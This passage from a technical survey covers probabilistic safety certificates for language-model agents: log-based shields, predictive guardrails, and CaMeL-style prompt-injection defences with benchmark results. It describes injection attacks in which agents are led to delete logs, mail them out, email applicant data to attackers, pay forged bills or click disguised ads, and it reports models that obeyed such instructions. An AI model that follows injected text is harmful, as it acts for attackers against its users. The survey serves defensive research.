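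Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their tails. An operator could therefore test for distribution shift, find nothing, and still have a badly wrong forecast. They also tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word as the risk. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

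To address this, Jones and colleagues change the model itself. They repeatedly split a collection of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test matches the result in the deployment. This reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2 on new sets of toxic prompts. But training could include only the kinds of prompt they had collected, so it would not cover a new kind of user. For example, lawyers might start using a model for contracts a year after its launch, when a newer version becomes good enough. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that new uses like this could make their forecasts inaccurate.

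### The model's error as a bounded input

Another approach, from control engineering, avoids describing users at all. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model supervises a faster conventional controller, for instance by choosing its targets or limits every few seconds or minutes. The conventional controller already has a stability proof. The user's words affect the plant only through the values the model chooses, so the certificate can treat errors in those values as the disturbance.

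Write θ* for the ideal setting and θ* + δ for the one that the language model chooses. Du and Chan assume that large errors are rare:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

where β gives the largest allowed probability of an error above ε. They also assume that the controller's command changes by at most a fixed multiple of δ. If the loop is input-to-state stable, meaning that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations, an error of limited size can then do only limited harm.

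The temperature example from the first section makes this concrete. At each step the controller closes a fifth of the gap between the room's temperature and its target, and outside disturbances add at most 1 degree. If the language model's target is wrong by at most D degrees, then

deviation(next) = 0.8 × deviation + 0.2 × target error + disturbance

and the same calculation as before gives a limit of (0.2D + 1)/0.2, or D + 5. An error of 2 degrees in the target therefore raises the limit from 5 degrees to 7.

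It is hard to find a credible D. Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem", and they accept that a language model's error is not yet a bounded disturbance. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong output, so its probabilities don't show how large the error is. A limit that holds for most choices can also fail over many choices. If 1 per cent of choices exceed D, independently of one another, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one in a series of 100 will exceed it.

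Du and Chan suggest conformal prediction as one way to bound the model's error. An engineer would collect requests with known correct settings, record the model's error on each, and choose a limit that about 5 per cent of the errors exceed. The error on a new request then has about a 95 per cent chance of staying within that limit, provided that the request is exchangeable with the old ones. But exchangeability is an assumption about what people will type, which the approach was supposed to avoid.

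A limit built into the interface is easier to defend. If the thermostat accepts only targets between 15 and 25 degrees and the right target is also in that range, D cannot exceed 10. The resulting limit of 15 degrees is loose, but it doesn't depend on the language model or its users. Du and Chan also describe shields, which limit the effect of an error regardless of its cause.

Neither solution extends easily to a chatbot. Temperature has a scale, so choosing 21 instead of 20 is a small error, but the settings in Du and Chan's survey can also include a choice of mode, and confusing "heat" with "cool" is a large error. A missing "not" in a written answer can also be a large error. A chatbot also has no fast controller to correct the conversation after a bad reply, and sometimes there is no agreed ideal answer from which to measure the error.

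### Users who drift and adversaries who search

Ordinary users change how they use a model over time, but they are not trying to make it fail. They find new uses for it, and a news event can send thousands of them to the same topic. If 1 per cent of conversations differ from the assumed distribution, the overall failure rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point. An operator can therefore limit the damage by repeating the test on a sample of recent conversations, as long as it tests often enough to keep up with the changes. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries, which could rise before any harmful reply appears.

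Drift is harder to handle when the model itself causes it. A user who gets a strange answer may ask an even stranger question, just as the heater in the first section drew more power because the room was warmer. Records of an earlier model's users may therefore be of little use for predicting how people will respond to its replacement.

An adversary looks for the worst message instead of a typical one, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. If someone sent the original wording of the xenophobia request to Llama-3.1-8B 250 times, the estimated chance of any harmful reply would be about 1 in 30,000. If they instead split the 250 messages evenly among the 25 paraphrases, the ten copies of the worst paraphrase alone would give them a 96 per cent chance. The adversary may need only one harmful reply, and these messages could be too small a share of all traffic to noticeably change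 the overall failure rate.

Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt, and Wang and colleagues' intervals cover only the adaptation to refusals that one of their processes specifies. The guarantee from erasing tokens holds against someone who searches for tokens to add, because it covers every sequence of up to d added tokens, but it does not cover rephrasing the request. The thermostat's limit of 15 degrees still holds, because rephrasing does not widen the range of targets that the thermostat accepts.

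## A tool-using agent certified from its own logs

An interface can limit an agent's actions just as it limits the thermostat's targets. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by issuing tool calls, which are requests for ordinary software to do something, such as read a file or send a message. A shield can check each request before the software carries it out. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) compute a certificate for such a shield from an agent's logs. They treat the language model as an unknown controller and the software around it as the plant. The certificate is an upper bound on the probability that the agent does irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls. It holds for any language model behind the shield, so a developer can replace the model without computing a new certificate.

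### From transcript to state

The complete state of an agent is its transcript, which keeps growing. Baheri and Wei replace it with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses. Their file-system example has four: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it has permission to write, whether it has confirmation for the change, and whether it has already issued a destructive call. Each of the 16 possible combinations is a state.

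The agent chooses from six calls: read, chmod (which changes permissions), write, delete, send and halt. Halting ends the task and hands it to a human. The shield lists the calls it permits in each state, always including halt.

The certificate rests on four assumptions:

- The facts capture all relevant history. Given the current facts and the call, the rest of the transcript has no effect on the probabilities of what happens next.
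- Harm is irreversible, so a harmful state stays harmful.
- Stopping is safe in every state where no harm has occurred yet.
- The environment does not adapt to the agent. The same call in the same state has the same probabilities of each result, whichever model issued it.

The Markov assumption restricts only the plant, so the language model can base its choices on the whole transcript, choose at random or follow an attacker's instructions.

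The irreversibility assumption is easy to meet, because an engineer can add a fact that records whether harm has ever occurred. Safe stopping is plausible for small edits to files, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave it unusable. The fourth assumption fits a file system, which deletes a file no matter who asks, better than it fits a human colleague, who may respond differently to a more persuasive model. The engineer also has to record every detail that affects the result, such as the path of the file to delete.

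### The worst case over all controllers

If the probabilities were known, this would be a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k calls from state s that any controller could bring about with permitted calls. V₀ is 1 in harmful states and 0 elsewhere. For every state in which the agent has neither done harm nor halted,

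Vₖ(s) = the maximum, over permitted calls a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This calculation is called value iteration. A controller with a longer memory cannot exceed the result, because under the Markov assumption its memory has no effect on the probabilities.

In practice nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so a robust Markov decision process replaces them with an uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces this extension to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Finding the best policy for an arbitrary set is computationally intractable in general, so researchers usually give each state, or each state-action pair, its own set. The classical algorithms then need only small changes, as Grand-Clément explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Robust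 value iteration finds the worst probabilities for one state-action pair at a time.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a game between an agent that chooses actions and an adversary that chooses probabilities from the sets. Its shield permits exactly the policies that are safe against every such adversary. Baheri and Wei's calculation treats the agent as hostile too, so both players choose whatever makes harm most likely. Baheri and Wei's main addition is a way to use ordinary logs, in which the agent decided which calls to make and some pairs hardly occur.

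### What the logs establish

For each pair of state and call, Baheri and Wei calculate how often each next state followed in the logs. The confidence set around this estimate contains every distribution that differs from it by a total of at most

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵐ − 2) × R / δ ) )

Here n is the number of logged results used, m is the number of next states the engineer lists as possible, R is the number of pairs, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one of the sets misses the true distribution. The total sums the differences over all next states, so moving a probability of x from one outcome to another counts as 2x. The worst distribution in the set therefore moves a probability of up to β/2 from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

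Suppose the two listed outcomes of a call to save a file are saving it correctly and permanently overwriting another file. The logs contain 1,000 saves, all correct. With R = 20 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.116, so the calculation uses a 5.8 per cent chance of overwriting a file on each save. For a task with ten saves, the certified risk is 45 per cent. Certifying a risk of 5 per cent for the same task would take about 128,000 saves, all correct.

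This is a loose bound for rare events. The Clopper–Pearson intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use would put the risk per save below 1 per cent with the same 1,000 results. However, Baheri and Wei's proof extends to logs in which the probabilities depend slightly on history.

An agent's earlier results influence which calls it makes next, so the number of results for a pair can depend on what those results were. For example, an agent that stops using a tool after the tool first fails leaves a biased sample. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each pair before looking at the logs, use the first n results and discard the rest. If a pair has fewer than n results, its set contains every distribution over the listed outcomes.

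Under this rule, an action that never appears in the logs counts as maximally uncertain. If the logs contained no saves, the set would include a distribution in which every save overwrites something, so the certified risk would be 100 per cent and the shield would have to forbid saving. The shield could still permit an unlogged action if none of the listed outcomes could lead to harm.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every confidence set contains the true probabilities. When they do, robust value iteration can't underestimate the risk at any step, because it takes the maximum over sets that include the true probabilities. The final value is therefore an upper bound on the risk of every controller that uses only permitted calls, which proves the theorem.

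The argument also holds for all shields at once, so the engineer can choose a shield using the same logs that certify it. Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting everything. It then forbids one call in one state at a time until the certified risk is within the budget, preferring calls whose removal reduces the risk most for the least loss of usefulness. A solution always exists because a shield that permits only halting has zero risk.

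*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) raises a difficulty with filters for agents. When a filter blocks a call, the agent proposes something else, so the logs of an unfiltered agent may not show how a filtered one will behave. Baheri and Wei's theorem also deals with this difficulty, because it covers every controller and so doesn't depend on how the agent reacts to a refusal.

### Tests on a grid and a file system

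The first test used a 7-by-7 grid, with each cell representing a state of the agent and a harmful 3-by-3 block in the middle. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner within 16 moves, and each move had a 16 per cent chance of slipping. Because Baheri and Wei had set the probabilities themselves, they could calculate the true risk exactly.

A shield built from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk budget of 0.10 had a certified risk of 0.072. Its true worst-case risk was 0.009. A controller that played the worst permitted strategy did harm in about 1 per cent of 40,000 episodes, which agrees with the true risk.

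They then drew 100 new sets of logs with 2,500 episodes each and another 100 with 12,000, and built a shield from each set. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the budget in all 100 cases at each size. The theorem allows about five failures per hundred, so the method is more cautious than it needs to be. Part of that caution comes from discarding logged results. The shield built from 12,000 episodes forbade 50.5 per cent of state-call pairs, but would have forbidden only 25.5 per cent if the method could have used every result.

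In the file-system test, the agent had to get confirmation and then make a change in the production directory. It could do harm either by gaining write permission there before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. The table compares five shields built from these logs. The risk budget was 0.05, each task allowed at most ten calls, and the results are averages over 200 random seeds.

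| Shield | Certified risk | True risk with a hostile controller | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probabilities treated as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certificate for the scripted agent only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The first shield, which Baheri and Wei call the plug-in baseline, assigned the harmful sequences zero probability because the logs did not contain them. It therefore certified zero risk, but a hostile controller caused harm on every seed. The second certificate was correct for the scripted agent but did not cover any other agent. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade only four of the 96 pairs.

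They then used the same shield with seven controllers: the scripted agent and three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024, with each size run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file the agent read contained a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that the agent may follow as if they came from its user. The injected instructions were to delete the production logs and mail them out.

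Without the shield, between zero and 84.7 per cent of episodes ended in harm, depending on the controller. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes did, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The largest model, run without randomness, followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks when it had no shield. The shield blocked the deletion each time, and the model completed 55.3 per cent of its tasks with or without the shield.

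For the middle-sized model, the shield raised the completion rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. That model tended to change permissions before obtaining confirmation. When the shield refused the call and prompted the model again, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model, run without randomness, kept proposing the forbidden call until the shield halted it, so it completed no tasks but did no harm.

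These are small models in a simple sandbox. The theorem would still hold for a stronger model, but that model might be better at finding results that the engineer had not listed.

### When history matters

The Markov assumption is the hardest to meet, so Baheri and Wei calculate the cost of a small violation. Let η be the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities after two histories with the same facts and the same call. Over T calls, this adds at most

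Tη/2

to the certified risk. With the ten calls of the file-system test, an η of 0.01 adds 0.05, which is the whole risk budget.

An η of 0.01 is a very small dependence. In the example with saved files, suppose the software overwrites something in 0.5 per cent of saves when the disk is nearly full, and never otherwise. If none of the facts records how full the disk is, η is 0.01. The scripted agent that produced the logs may never have filled the disk. A new model that fills it and then saves ten times has a 4.9 per cent chance of doing harm, almost exactly the amount the formula gives.

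The actual increase in risk can be smaller. It is zero if no listed outcome of any permitted call can lead to harm, because history dependence only shifts probability among listed outcomes. This may be true of the file-system shield. Its certified risk was 0.00, whereas with 4,000 results per pair, a call with harm among its listed outcomes would have a certified risk of at least 2 per cent each time it was made. The shield was therefore probably safe in that test more because it forbade the right four pairs than because its estimates were precise.

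### Testing the facts against the logs

In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) developed what they believed was the first valid statistical test of the Markov assumption for sequential decisions. Baheri and Wei use a simpler test that checks, for each pair of state and call, whether the next state still depends on the state before the current one. It found no such dependence in any of the 160 pairs with enough data on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they deleted the fact that records confirmation, the test detected the defect in 4 of the 7 pairs it could examine.

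The test cannot show that η is small enough, because a difference of 0.01 would use up the budget and the test's noise is far larger than that. In the file system, the largest measured difference was 0.08, which would add 0.42 to the certified risk if it were real. But randomly shuffling the data often produced differences of up to 0.20, so the measurement was mostly noise. On the grid, where the assumption holds exactly, the measured difference was still 0.14.

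The test also looks only one step back and covers only pairs that the logged agent visited. When Baheri and Wei included the previous call as well as the previous state, the data became too sparse. Detections fell from four to two, and on the grid no pair had enough data left to test. As in Smith and Doyle's model validation, the data can refute a set of facts but never certify one. An engineer who adds a fact after a failed test should use fresh logs for the certificate, because the theorem assumes that the facts were fixed beforehand.

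Shi and colleagues show that if the next result depends on something hidden, such as free disk space, the Markov assumption can fail no matter how many earlier measurements the state includes.

Records of a more realistic agent do show a dependence on history. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, collected 357 traces of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, working on office and programming tasks in a simulated environment. They sorted each step into one of five risk levels. The current level predicted the next one correctly in 75.3 per cent of cases, the last two levels in 81.6 per cent and the last three in 83.6 per cent, and a statistical test rejected the Markov assumption. But their model describes the agent and its environment together, so the extra dependence may come from the language model's memory, which Baheri and Wei's assumption allows.

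### A missing reply or a false fact

The guarantee also fails if a tool can return a result that the engineer did not list. Suppose a delete call can follow a link into the protected directory, but the list for that call omits this. The certified risk could then be zero while the true risk is anything up to 100 per cent. More logs would correct the certificate only if the missing result occurred in them, and by then the agent might already have deleted protected files.

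The engineer could avoid the problem by listing every state as a possible result of every call, but the certificate would be much weaker. With all 16 states listed and 4,000 results per pair, each call except halting would have a certified risk of at least 4 per cent, and ten such calls together more than a third. The method therefore relies heavily on the engineer knowing what each tool cannot do. It succeeded against harms absent from the logs because the engineer had known to list them as possible.

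The facts themselves can be wrong. Software can check whether an agent has write permission, but Ray points out that some policies depend on judgements, such as whether an email contains personal information. Only a fallible classifier can decide that, and an error rate measured on ordinary emails may not hold for emails an attacker has written to evade it. If the classifier misses the personal information, the shield uses the list for the wrong state.

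Prompt injection is covered only as long as it affects what the agent proposes. An attacker who could forge the confirmation would change a fact, and the shield would then permit the write. The attack in Baheri and Wei's test did not try this. (Information-flow defences address such forgeries by tracking where each piece of text came from.)

A software update can also invalidate the certificate by changing how often tool calls misfire. A monitor that tests the confidence sets by betting against them could detect this change from the live logs, though only after enough calls.

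### Predicting what one agent will do

A certificate can also describe the agent and its environment together. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from one agent's recorded behaviour and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no other study of probabilistic safety among those it included.

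In simulated household tasks, the agent did something unsafe in 40.6 per cent of cases without the monitor. The strictest setting, which stopped the agent, cut this to 2.6 per cent but also cut the share of completed tasks from 59.4 to 10.4 per cent. Warning the agent and letting it try again gave a better balance, with 14.1 per cent of cases unsafe and 47.7 per cent of tasks completed.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 traces, but by their own analysis, certifying the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000 traces. They also note that their guarantee covers errors in the estimated probabilities but not a poor choice of facts. Since the chain includes the agent's behavior, changing the language model would require learning a new chain.

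### Guardrails that ask a model to look ahead

Both methods need an engineer to define the states. Predictive guardrails avoid this by asking a language model to predict the consequences of each action. *SafePred* (2026), which describes an early design, reported consistent safety gains with predictors of different sizes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more closely in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using SafePred's prediction method.

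Four agents attempted two collections of tasks, one of digital office work and one of simulated household chores. Each agent worked under three conditions: without predictions, with a predictor it could choose to consult, and with a compulsory check that blocked risky actions and asked for a revision. The same language model acted as agent and predictor. The table shows a safety score from 0 to 100 for the digital tasks and the percentage completed with confirmed safety for the household tasks.

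| Agent | Digital: none | Digital: optional | Digital: compulsory | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

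The compulsory check raised all four agents' safety scores in the digital tasks but helped only one agent in the household tasks. With the check, agents used 6.3 times as many tokens as they did without predictions in the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash's completion score in the digital tasks fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

Small differences in the table may mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra's result on the household tasks was 5.5 points lower with the optional predictor available than without it, but the model never used the predictor, so the predictions cannot have caused the drop.

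Zhao and colleagues also compared seven models' predictions with recorded outcomes. Many of the models had high overall accuracy because most actions were harmless, but they missed a large share of the risky ones. Several were much worse at detecting risks beyond the immediate action.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the explanations in Qwen3.5-27B's compulsory check with irrelevant text. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while the completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take this as evidence that agents don't make proper use of the content of predictions. However, they left the predictor's verdict of risky or safe intact, so the check could still block actions on that basis.

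Reversing the verdicts as well produced a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. The reversed check probably blocked most harmless actions, so the agent had few chances to do anything wrong. A shield that permits only halting would have a perfect safety score for the same reason.

Accurate predictions didn't solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a copy of the environment and reported the real result, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Checking one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. In an example from Dhodapkar and Pishori, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. Each step looks acceptable, but together they leak the data. Value iteration takes such sequences into account, as long as the facts record what the agent has read.

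A predictor can lower its risk estimate even though the danger is unchanged. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The check blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its output still listed the strip as live. The agent poured the water and failed the safety test. A shield of Baheri and Wei's type that forbade pouring next to a live strip would have blocked the second attempt too, because the facts were the same, but only if an engineer had thought to include the power strip.

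## Agents designed to treat all outside text as hostile

The shield learned from logs depends on an engineer listing every relevant fact and every result a tool can return. Nobody can make such a list for what an attacker might write in an email or on a web page. Some security researchers therefore assume nothing about the text and limit what it can influence. The uncertainty set then contains every possible text, so an attacker cannot get outside it with unexpected wording.

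Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It extends an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that an ordinary agent receives the user's request and any outside text as one stream of tokens, and no known method makes a model reliably follow instructions in one part while treating the other only as information. CaMeL uses two models to keep the request and the outside text separate.

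### From a request to a blocked call

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. In CaMeL, only the planning model sees this request, and it never sees any outside text. It writes a short program:

1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Ask the second model which document Bob wanted, according to the notes.
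3. Ask the second model for Bob's address, according to the notes.
4. Fetch the document.
5. Email the document to the address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The second model reads the notes and returns values, but it can't call tools or change the program. The interpreter stores these values without showing them to the planning model.

Suppose an attacker has added instructions to the notes to delete the user's files and to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The instruction to delete files has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes anything. The false address might work, because the second model may well return it, and step 5 would then send the document there. Willison's original design had this weakness.

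CaMeL addresses this by labelling every value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes. The address came from the notes, which other people can edit, so it counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that uses these labels to allow or deny the call. If the policy for email requires a trusted recipient, such as someone in the user's address book, the interpreter blocks step 5 or asks the user to approve it.

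The interpreter blocks the email to Bob if he isn't in the address book, even if the notes are genuine, because it doesn't check whether an address looks suspicious.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

CaMeL's guarantee is conditional, like every other certificate:

*If the user is honest, the labels and policies are right, and the interpreter tracks every route that data can take, then no outside text can add a tool call to the plan or cause a call that the policies forbid.*

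*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first half of this control-flow integrity and shows how the assumption of an honest user can fail when agents work together. In the paper's test, a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL without data policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, a messaging service. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and it ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent pasted into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

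Each agent had followed a plan based only on what it took to be its user's request, so all three certificates held even though the system as a whole failed. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On average across five models, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with separate channels.

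Labels and policies can be wrong too. If an engineer marks the meeting notes as trusted, the attacker's address passes the check, and the log shows only permitted calls. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that policies are a burden to write and maintain, and they warn that users who must approve many actions may tire and start approving all of them. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks a plan before it runs, which allows policies about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. But it still relies on correct labels, as CaMeL does.

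The hardest assumption to check is that the interpreter tracks every route information can take. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several routes that CaMeL's labels miss. For example, a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, but CaMeL updates a label only when a step runs. The interpreter also doesn't track the software that retries failed plans, so each failure can leak a little information.

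Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents to close such gaps. A computer-checked proof shows that untrusted data cannot change the probabilities of trusted results, except through exceptions the program states openly. The proof doesn't cover what someone might learn from whether a program finishes.

### False content and an unchanged plan

An attacker can do harm without adding any call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a computer-checked analysis of agents with two models, finds that an injection can produce a wrong answer that the plan then uses. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a false review can make a bad hotel sound good. The interpreter would have nothing to block, and its log would look normal. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explicitly exclude wrong answers from the guarantee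 of a related design.

Better labels would not help when a user asks an agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and an attacker has replaced the bill with another. Garby and colleagues' agent paid the attacker in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both involving this task. Labels could prevent this only by blocking every payment based on a file, including payments of genuine bills. The CaMeL paper describes the same attack and places it outside its threat model.

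False content can also determine which part of a plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan needs branches for many situations the planning model cannot see, such as a website that opens with a cookie notice. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can then trigger the branch for closing such notices, so that the agent clicks on the advertisement. The paper calls this branch steering. Policies offer little protection against it, because a click can do anything from logging in to deleting data, depending on where it lands.

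In an extreme case, a fixed plan restricts almost nothing. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, one task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program with a step for every tool the file might call for. The program never changed, but whoever wrote the file could choose the actions.

### Task completion on AgentDojo

Most of these designs have results on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures both usefulness and resistance to prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account, gives 629 test cases. In each, the attacker's text appears somewhere the agent is likely to read it. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed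 the user's task and whether the attacker's goal came about, because the injected text might also fool a language model used as a judge.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo using GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
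| None | 82.7 | 59.8 | 47.0 |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 87.6 | 63.7 | 44.6 |
| Classifier that detects injections | 40.1 | 24.0 | 9.5 |
| CaMeL with policies | 38.0 | 40.7 | 0.2 |
| Kairos | 85.1 | 69.5 | 2.7 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from its own run of CaMeL, in which no attack succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 tasks.

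Much of this loss comes from the policies. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 66.7 per cent of the banking tasks without policies and 37.5 per cent with them. Many of these tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, such as a bill in a file that it has to pay. In practice a user could approve such a payment, but Hempel and colleagues' tests allowed no approvals, so their figure probably understates what CaMeL could do with an attentive user.

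Fixing the plan in advance also lowers the share of tasks an agent completes, by an amount that depends on the planning model. Odersky and colleagues reproduce figures from CaMeL's designers in which the agent completed 1.4 per cent of the travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3 per cent with o4-mini. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

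The fixed plan may account for much of the low rate of successful attacks. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of banking task and attack, and found that in 97 of them the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. A fixed plan should stop these without any labels, so only the other 47 test whether the labels and policies work.

Defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. Such tests are the main evidence for defences that rely on a model's judgement, whereas CaMeL's guarantee covers every text and so does not depend on them. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) proves that a certificate issued after a finite test cannot rule out an adversary who changes behaviour afterwards, so monitoring must continue, perhaps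 with a betting monitor, and must be able to revoke the certificate.

### Designs that recover some of the lost tasks

Several designs from 2026 try to keep CaMeL's protection while completing more tasks. Garby and colleagues let the planning model write exceptions into its program before it sees any outside data, for instance to allow a payment based on a particular file. Their agent completed 75 per cent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies, but the exceptions let two payment attacks succeed. When the team removed the exceptions in tests with two other models, no attack succeeded, but completion fell by 12.5 percentage points with one model and 10.4 with the other.

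Odersky and colleagues check programs before they run. Their agent writes code in Scala, a programming language whose compiler can reject any program that might send secret data somewhere it shouldn't go. In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without this protection, secrets leaked in 2 trials with one model and 11 with the other. Some trials had a malicious user, so the guarantee against leaks doesn't depend on the user being honest, though it does depend on the compiler and the library that handles secrets being correct. On AgentDojo, one attack in 1,926 counted as successful, when the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation. With o4-mini, however, the agent completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four settings.

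Kairos, designed by Hempel and colleagues, gives up part of the guarantee. It runs the whole agent inside a virtual machine and holds back doubtful file changes and outgoing messages while the agent continues working. A separate language model later decides whether to release them. This guarantees that nothing leaves the machine without a decision, but not that the decision is right, because the deciding model also reads outside text that may be written to persuade it. When Hempel and colleagues replaced this model with a rule that refuses every doubtful action, the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, close to CaMeL's figure. Against an adaptive attacker on a related benchmark, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence.

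Kairos also works on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent discovers along the way. On a benchmark of such tasks with no attacks, it completed 51.7 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for an undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of this comparison because it must settle its program before the task begins.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen face the same difficulty. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL retained at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, and its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) instead writes a small new program before each action. The software hides all untrusted parts of the screen, and the program fixes in advance what the agent may ask about them and how it may use the answers. If the task is to copy a customer's review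 into a product description, the review determines what the agent types but not which field it types into.

On 400 web tasks with three recent models, Secure-CUA completed 53.55 per cent, an unprotected agent 55.12 per cent and CaMeL's computer version 13.17 per cent. None of these runs included an attack, so the case for Secure-CUA's security depends on its proof. That proof assumes that the software has information on which parts of each page outsiders can write. A shop's own website might supply this information, but an agent that browses unfamiliar sites would need another source.

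### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Nolan (December 2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI thinks there may never be a full solution to prompt injection in AI browsers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise sees "a good chance" that the attacks will always remain possible, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

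CyberScoop quotes the centre comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because databases can accept commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

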